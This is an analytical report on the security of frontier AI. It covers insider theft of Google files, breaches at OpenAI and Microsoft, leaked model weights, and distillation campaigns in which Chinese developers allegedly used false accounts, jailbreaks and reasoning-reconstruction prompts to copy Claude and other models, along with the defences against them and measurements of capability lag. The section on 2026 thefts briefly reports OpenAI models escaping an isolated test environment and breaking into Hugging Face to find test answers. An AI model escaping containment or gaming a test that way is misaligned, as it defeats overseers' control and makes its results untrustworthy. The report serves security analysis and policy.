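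While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan, which offered to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding also applied to a state-backed talent programme in Shanghai. He said in his application that he planned to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty*.

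Ding's methods were simple. According to the original indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the note-taking program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which kept Google from noticing at once. When he was in China, an intern used his badge to make him appear to be in the office. Google became suspicious only in December 2023, about nineteen months after the first upload, when it noticed new uploads from China. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his earlier activity only after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan.

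In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts on 20 August. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria ruled that no rational jury could have been sure that Ding did so while he was copying the files. Ding applied to the Shanghai programme in late 2023, months after the copying that the charges covered, so his application did not establish what he had known or intended at the time.

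The judge let the trade-secret convictions stand and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He seems to have found the theft both serious and clumsy. At the sentencing he called it "systematic" and "brazen", but in his August ruling he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

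The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related firms. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its first funding, which MiraclePlus denies in The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that China's AI progress has nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

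The courts have not so far found that Ding stole for the Chinese state, so the case is much better evidence about Google's defences than about state espionage. An employee with no special equipment took years of engineering work from one of the world's richest technology companies. Google might have taken longer to find out if he had not advertised himself to investors, and a trained agent would presumably have been more careful.

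### Break-ins at OpenAI and Microsoft

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and took details of how the company designed its technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives believed that he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They told the staff and the board in April 2023 but informed neither the public nor the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

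Microsoft, whose data centres run many of OpenAI's models, has suffered two serious intrusions by states. In late November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old test account and used it to read the email of senior managers and of legal and security staff. The account lacked multifactor login, which RAND expects even at SL1. Microsoft discovered the intrusion in January 2024, and said in March that the hackers had since reached some of its source code.

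In the other intrusion, in 2023, Chinese state hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins to the email accounts of about two dozen organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion. When a federal review board reported on the case the following year, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

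Neither state is known to have taken an AI model from Microsoft. But the company could not work out how a key, one of its most sensitive secrets, was stolen, even after discovering the theft. A thief can also use stolen model weights without leaving the traces that a stolen key leaves when someone logs in with it.

### Models that leaked

The public has twice obtained the weights of a well-known model against the developer's wishes. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models and said an employee of a customer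 with early access had leaked it.

Neither leak was a state operation or a break-in, since people with legitimate access to the files passed them on. The leaks are therefore weak evidence of how well a company can guard weights that it never shares. But they are relevant to proposals to give frontier weights to selected partners or allied governments, because one careless recipient can make the weights public.

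### Thefts in 2026

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, also published in February 2026, reported that Google's analysts had not seen state-backed hacking groups attack frontier models directly.

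Later in the year, hackers became more interested in AI companies' property. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* summarises the new edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's report, published on 8 September. It describes a Chinese state group, which Google calls UNC6508, that specifically seeks out unpublished AI research. UNC6508's known targets are academic, medical and military research institutions in North America, not the frontier companies, perhaps because those institutions are easier to enter.

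Criminals have stolen models as well. In one case, hackers took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish them unless it paid a ransom. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports another case, in which hackers took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI. A stolen "model" usually includes its weights, so the healthcare case may be the kind of theft that the International AI Safety Report had not found. But the thieves wanted money, and they took a specialised medical model rather than a frontier model.

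The best-known AI intrusion of 2026 happened in July. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI's own models escaped from a test environment that the company had described as highly isolated and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state appears to have become public since the International AI Safety Report.

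### What the lack of a known theft shows

How much weight this silence deserves depends on how likely a successful theft would be to become public. Let *p* be the probability that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, as someone would judge it before considering the silence, and *d* the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. There are two ways to hear nothing. Either no theft took place, with probability 1 − *p*, or one did and stayed secret, with probability *p*(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *pd*, so the probability of a theft, given the silence, is

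*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a theft has occurred, and no theft has been publicly reported. If nine in ten thefts become public, that person should lower the estimate to about 9 percent. If only one in ten does, the estimate should fall only to about 47 percent.

The lower value of *d* seems more realistic for a good intelligence service. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some critical networks for at least five years. Intruders spent about four years in Starwood's hotel reservation system before Marriott, the chain's new owner, found them in 2018. The race to build frontier models only began in earnest around 2023, so a careful theft could easily still be undiscovered.

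A company that does discover a theft may keep quiet. OpenAI kept quiet for more than a year about a case it considered minor. Governments also hide what they know to avoid revealing how they found out. Even California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires companies to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

The public cases are also a misleading sample, because in most of them the thief had a reason to attract attention. Extortionists have to tell the victim what they took. The people who leaked Llama and the Mistral model wanted others to download them, and Ding wanted investors. A spy who has copied a frontier model has good reason to stay quiet, so that he can keep his access and copy the next one.

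But the silence is stronger evidence against Andreessen's picture, in which China receives all American AI research and code every night. China would need access to every important laboratory and would have to keep it as the laboratories changed their systems and staff. Each separate operation adds to the risk of exposure. If *n* independent operations each have a chance *d* of becoming public, the chance that all of them stay secret is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* is 5 percent, five operations all stay secret about 77 percent of the time, and forty only about 13 percent. So the silence is weak evidence against one well-placed source in each of five companies, and fairly strong evidence against dozens of separate thefts. Nightly downloads through the same hidden access would count as one operation.

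Two other points cast some doubt on Harris and Harris's assumption that China steals everything and passes it on to its companies. First, Google says it now regularly faces coordinated attempts to copy its models by questioning them, some using more than 100 million prompts, and Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of the same practice. A developer that already had the weights and training code would have little need to do this. Second, Ding's knowledge of Google's systems would not have been much of a selling point in 2023 if China's leading AI firms already had the plans. Neither point is decisive, since an intelligence service might keep what it steals to itself, and Ding's investors would not have known what it held.

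Andreessen was therefore right that security is weak. The companies themselves don't promise to keep out determined states, and Ding's theft took less ingenuity than bribing a cleaner to use a USB stick. But no public evidence supports the claim of total penetration, and some contradicts it. A security planner can still reasonably assume the worst, because preparing for a theft that never happened does far less harm than ignoring one that did. That assumption doesn't show that secrecy is already pointless, which would be true only if China actually had the models. If only some methods had leaked, the weights would still be worth guarding.

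## Can a rival copy a model by questioning it?

A rival can train its own model on the answers a developer sells, without stealing the model's weights. This is called distillation. For much of 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, and tried several ways to stop it.

### How distillation works

The copier first chooses the abilities it wants and writes prompts that require them. A program can turn a few templates into tens of thousands of variations. The copier sends the prompts to the teacher model, stores the replies, and then filters them. It can run code to see whether it works, compare mathematical answers with known solutions, and have another model score the rest. Finally, it trains the student model on the remaining prompts and replies.

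This training uses the same next-token prediction that developers use to build a model in the first place, except that the text comes from the teacher. For a prompt *x* and a reply made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the student's error is

*L* = −[log *q*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *q*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *q*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *q* is the probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's reply, given everything before it. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in the formula, so the copier doesn't need them. The two models can differ in size and design, because the copier is matching the teacher's behaviour. A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible tokens, so it gets more information from each reply. An outside customer usually sees only the finished text, so they need more of it.

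Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small case in November 2024, according to The Straits Times. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because a Chinese team pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

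A student model learns more from replies that include the reasoning. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards, training the student on its own attempts rather than on Claude's answers. Other prompts had Claude invent tasks for this kind of training.

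### What the copier still needs

Qwen2.5-72B could already write, program and reason before the Shanghai researchers began working on it. Someone has to build such a base model first, and distillation supplies only a small part of the text needed to train it. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its reply. Anthropic did not give their average length, but at an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 32 billion tokens. The largest Llama 3.1 model was trained on roughly 15 trillion, more than 450 times as many.

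The rival therefore needs chips for the base model, and more for filtering and any training with rewards. It also needs people who know what to ask and how to mix the answers with other data. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and gives this as a reason to restrict their sale.

A model trained on another model's answers mostly gains the abilities that the prompts cover. The campaigns that Anthropic described concentrated on coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. The copier doesn't get the original model's other abilities, its training data or its code. The copy also tends not to learn to refuse dangerous requests, because it picks this up only if the copier leaves refusals in the training examples.

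The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September 2026, saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." His claim is roughly true of pure imitation, but a student model that is also trained on tasks with checkable answers may overtake its teacher at those tasks. A company that saves months of work on coding through distillation can also assign its engineers to other problems.

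### The accusations

OpenAI told the House committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, "including through new, obfuscated methods", as Defense One (2026) reports. Later that month, Anthropic published the most detailed allegations by any company. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | What linked the traffic to the company |
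|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, replies that avoid censored topics | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, timing that fitted its published product plans |

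Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

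The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what each company gained. MiniMax accounts for almost 80 percent of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 30 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers used. Anthropic gives specific evidence and says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. But it has not published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

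The US government took up the accusation in April. A House Foreign Affairs Committee report, described by ASIS International, found that Chinese users kept their access through resellers and freely available "relay" software after American companies tightened their controls. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it describes industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, that use proxy accounts and jailbreaking (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). Kratsios named no company, but according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*, a State Department cable then named the three that Anthropic had accused.

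On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, announced in NSA (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies and called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Moonshot had allegedly used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and MiniMax had allegedly tried to persuade Anthropic's programming tool that it was a MiniMax product. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* puts the number of American models that Moonshot distilled at 18.

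The agencies said that DeepSeek's campaign helped it train its V3 and R1 models, and that its targets included Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three American models came out, so the agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. They also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure dates from December 2024, so only distillation before then could make it misleading.

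The agencies added that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this is an inference and that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to put cheap models into factories, but The Straits Times found no instruction in them for companies to distil American models.

### China's reply

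The Chinese embassy called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the American claims as groundless, said distillation was "a common practice" among AI companies worldwide, including American ones, and accused Washington of double standards. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports both ministries' statements.

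Distillation is common, as Anthropic says. American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. This answers the charge that the technique is illegitimate, but it doesn't address the false accounts or the use of a competitor's model against its terms.

Chinese officials seem to have been less dismissive in private. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice. It said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers.

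### How much did Chinese models gain?

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side estimated how much distillation contributed, and no independent researcher seems to have published an estimate. A proper estimate would require training the same model twice, once with American models' answers and once without, and only the developers have the data to do that.

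Better defences against distillation offer a rough substitute for that experiment. If Chinese developers depend on answers from American models, they should slow down when they lose them. In November 2026 there were signs that one developer, Z.AI, had slowed. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but fell behind schedule, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An anonymous source partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. In the same week, though, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion weights. The company claims that a new design lets it perform like models three or four times as large. If that is true, Z.AI's engineers can make progress of their own.

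Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026, and Kimi K3 was gaining users in the United States by early September. If the agencies are right about K3, Moonshot took no more than about three months to turn Fable's answers into part of a finished product. Three months would be far too short to train a large model from scratch, but it may be enough to improve one already in development.

Distillation therefore seems mainly to speed up a rival's own development. It helps a capable developer catch up on selected skills, but does much less for a country without chips or engineers. Both the American official and the Chinese sources could accept this, but they disagree about how far behind the Chinese models would be without distillation.

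### Theft, breach of contract or competition?

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's contract terms limit the use of their models' answers to train competing models. If Anthropic has identified the right companies, those companies broke those terms and lied about who they were. Fortune (2026) noted that people disagreed about where theft ended and standard industry practice began.

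Calling this kind of copying theft is harder to justify in law. American courts have refused copyright to works without a human author, so most of a model's answers are probably unprotected. Trade-secret law is more promising for the companies. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act allows reverse engineering, such as taking apart a purchased product to learn how it works, but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. Using 24,000 false accounts probably counts as misrepresentation. A company would still have to show that it had kept something secret, which would be difficult for answers it sells to millions of people but easier for reasoning it deliberately hides.

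The American companies are also in an awkward position to complain about distillation. CyberScoop notes that authors, artists and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. The cases differ because the distillers accepted a contract about training, while a novelist's readers never did. But anyone who thinks developers may train freely on published text has to explain why a model's writing deserves more protection than a person's.

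The public evidence fits breach of contract and deceptive access better than theft. The Chinese developers did not take the models from their owners, and someone paid for the access, though often at the resellers' heavily discounted prices. The label still matters because an American company would find it hard to enforce a contract against a developer in China, whereas Bessent said in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for distillation that amounts to intellectual-property theft.

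### The defences and their costs

Companies began by hiding the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. Copiers responded by asking models to reconstruct it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic introduced a function that stops users from altering the earlier part of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to find a model's mistakes, because they see less of how it reached an answer.

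Regional bans work worst against the best-organised copiers. A Chinese student or small business may give up when Claude is unavailable, while a large developer can buy access through a reseller. Identity checks make false accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers exploited those most often. The same checks also burden the honest students and researchers the programmes were meant to help.

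Companies also look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that reaches its usage limit immediately or thousands of near-identical prompts from different accounts. But because copiers are rare, even a good detector can flag more honest accounts than copiers. Suppose a company has ten million accounts and 24,000 of them belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90 percent of the copiers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other accounts would flag 21,600 copiers and nearly 100,000 honest accounts, so fewer than one in five flagged accounts would belong to a copier.

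Those errors become more serious under one of the September recommendations. The agencies advised companies to give suspected copiers slightly worse answers, such as ones with shallower reasoning, without telling them, because copiers who knew would switch accounts. They wanted companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. But a company can't always distinguish a copier from a large business customer or someone running a benchmark, and customers now know that their answers might be secretly degraded. A company could reduce the problem by acting only on groups of linked accounts, but it would then miss the more careful copiers.

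One company's defences can also push copiers to another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot switched to those companies' models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. The agencies therefore want developers, cloud providers and resellers to share what they know about suspicious accounts. SecureWorld observes that the agencies did not say who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have. If any company publishes the weights of a strong model, copiers can question it on their own machines, where no one can detect or limit them.

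Sanctions would punish copiers directly. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would have the government assess distillation attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The government could also put a developer on the Entity List, which would require American companies to obtain a licence before exporting to it. By mid-October it had not listed any developer over distillation, CTB with Zhou Zhou reports. The threat would probably do most to deter companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which want foreign customers and American chips. It would do little to deter a military laboratory that has neither. China has promised to retaliate.

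### Restricted release

These defences are separate from weight security, which protects the complete model, including abilities that nobody has thought to ask about. But even at RAND's highest security level, a rival could train on the answers that the company sells.

A company can largely prevent this kind of copying by limiting who may use the model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to help defenders, but the restriction also makes copying harder. A company with a few dozen known customers can learn how each one normally uses the model, and a rival has to take over or deceive one of them instead of opening another thousand accounts. Restricted release is therefore a stronger form of secrecy than an ordinary closed model, because it withholds the model's answers as well as its weights.

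It also gains time that a company can estimate. If a company withholds a model from the public for *w* months, and a rival needs *c* months after release to collect answers and train on them, the time needed for copying becomes

*t*꜀ = *w* + *c*

If *c* is three months and, as in the earlier illustration, China could build an equivalent model in eight, then withholding the model for five months means China would need eight months whether it copied the model or built its own. Withholding it longer gains nothing against China unless China's own development depends on answers from American models. In that case, withholding the best models also lengthens the time China needs to build one.

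Restricted release costs the company most of its sales, and the public gets neither the benefits of the model nor the chance to find its faults. Publishing test results would partly make up for the public's loss. A middle course is to sell the model generally but have it refuse certain requests, such as those for advanced hacking, except from approved users. A rival's model can't learn a skill from replies that the original never gives. This protects the skill only as long as the refusals hold, and Kratsios's complaint about jailbreaking suggests that copiers are already testing them.

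## Could China build equivalent models itself, and how long would it take?

Chinese developers can already build models about as good as the best American ones of a few months earlier. Most measurements from 2026 put their capability lag, the time between an ability first appearing in a leading model and appearing in a follower's, at four to eight months. But they built these models while they could query American models, read American research and perhaps use stolen methods. Nobody has measured how long they would need without that help.

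### The measurements

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of general ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates Chinese models one at a time, most thoroughly in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The newest figures come from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running collection of its findings.

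| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models, nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
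| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, by release date | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Several of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons now largely overlap because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American.

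The estimated lag depends a good deal on the method. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. It resampled its test data many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of the samples. This generous rule gives a lag of four months. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

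There are also reasons to think the true lag is longer. Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference may be an artefact, since people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may not run the Chinese models at their best. American companies also finish their models well before they release them, and a lag measured between release dates leaves that time out. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

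One set of AISI tests gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI puts less weight on this second result because it has fewer such networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

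### Did GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 close the gap?

David Sacks has claimed that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched American models. Z.ai itself placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 does match American models on some well-known tests. In CAISI's evaluation, it solved 98 percent of problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, and Opus 4.8 solved 96 percent. But nearly every strong model now does well on such problems, so they can't distinguish the best models from other strong ones.

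CAISI also has an unpublished programming test in which a model rewrites a tool in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 61, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored about 80. On this kind of work, GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker even than Opus 4.6. These results are good evidence against the claim, because Z.ai could not have trained its model for a test it had never seen. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

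Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, had a better claim to equivalence. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. In Arena's broader ranking of text models, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less.

A week later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reached very different results. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, K3 scored 32 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide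 margin*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target machine. The best American models did so for about half of the 41 flaws tested. The institutes call their results preliminary and did not express the gap in months.

K3 was close to the American frontier at building web pages and far behind it at breaking into computers. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason, and the public versions of American models do have safeguards against hacking requests, which could limit what K3 learned from them. A single figure for China's lag hides large differences between fields, and China may not be closest in the fields that matter most to a government.

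### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues think China could build equivalent models itself. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of "reasoning" models in September 2024, kept its lead for 8.5 months. Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the present era of AI agents, kept its lead for 4.8 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

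The trend covers only three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues chose where each one begins. In the latest era, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag still falls, but not by half. They also say they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although K3 may score higher on their tests.

Other evidence on whether the gap is narrowing is mixed. AISI's range of four to seven months on cyber tasks is down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's general measure rose slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

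A single large advance can also widen the lead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber ability. AISI's July comparison paired Chinese models with older American ones that had similar scores, so it could not show how long Chinese developers would take to match Mythos Preview. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time a follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The value of secrecy depends on the forward-looking gap, which nobody can measure until the follower reaches that level.

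### Why followers catch up

Reaching a given level of ability takes less compute every year. RAND reports that the compute needed to bring a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More developers can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and every developer, including the richest, can train a better model with the compute it already has (the performance effect). Abilities therefore spread, but the largest developers still tend to reach new ones first.

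Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses the same methods. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the follower can reach the ability that the leader has today once *g*ᵗ = 10, so

*t* = log 10 / log *g*

A company with a tenth of the compute needs about 2.1 years to match a frontier model if efficiency triples each year, and about 1.3 years if it grows sixfold. A tenfold gap is realistic for some companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together.

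The measured lags are much shorter than this, partly because the follower's compute grows too. If it grows by a factor *k* each year, the formula becomes

*t* = log 10 / log (*g* × *k*)

RAND estimates that training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. If the follower's compute grew as fast and efficiency tripled each year, *t* would be log 10 / log 15 years, or about ten months. The follower would still have only a tenth of the leader's compute, but the lag would be short because the whole field would be advancing so quickly.

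Most measurements of the lag are shorter than ten months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, came out less than six months after GPT-5. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 148 on the index against GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which is speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, more than eleven times as many.

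Followers make up the rest in several ways. They read published research, hire people who have worked for the leader, and train on answers from the leader's models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes training on those answers as the most useful of these shortcuts for a developer short of compute. Followers also benefit once one laboratory has shown that a result is possible, because they know it is worth a serious effort and waste less time on approaches that lead nowhere. Epoch AI compares this to the breaking of the four-minute mile.

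A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although public information was limited. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, but other laboratories could still see that longer reasoning gave better answers.

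The same essay gives reasons not to overstate this. Ideas and staff move in both directions, and a rich laboratory can copy a clever method from an open Chinese model as easily as a Chinese laboratory can copy one of its methods. A follower that learned every secret on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai also use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy the results. Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. It expects the gap to persist or grow over the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips.

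### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

RAND's 2026 report extends its earlier work on weights to algorithmic insights. It draws on 20 experts, who took part in or contributed to a workshop in May 2025. RAND lists 44 kinds of attack. Thirty-eight of them come from the report on weights, and the other six are mostly ways of overhearing, watching or questioning people:

- drawing information out of employees in conversation
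- getting it from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later passes on what it knows

A company can confine a file of weights to a few servers, but a method may exist at the same time in code, in notes, on a slide for managers and in the heads of everyone who has worked with it. RAND found no strong connection between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is compact enough to leak through a conversation at a party.

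The thief also needs less skill. The experts thought even amateurs could carry out several of the 44 attacks, such as using exposed passwords or tricking employees, since these depend on the defender's mistakes. They worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference.

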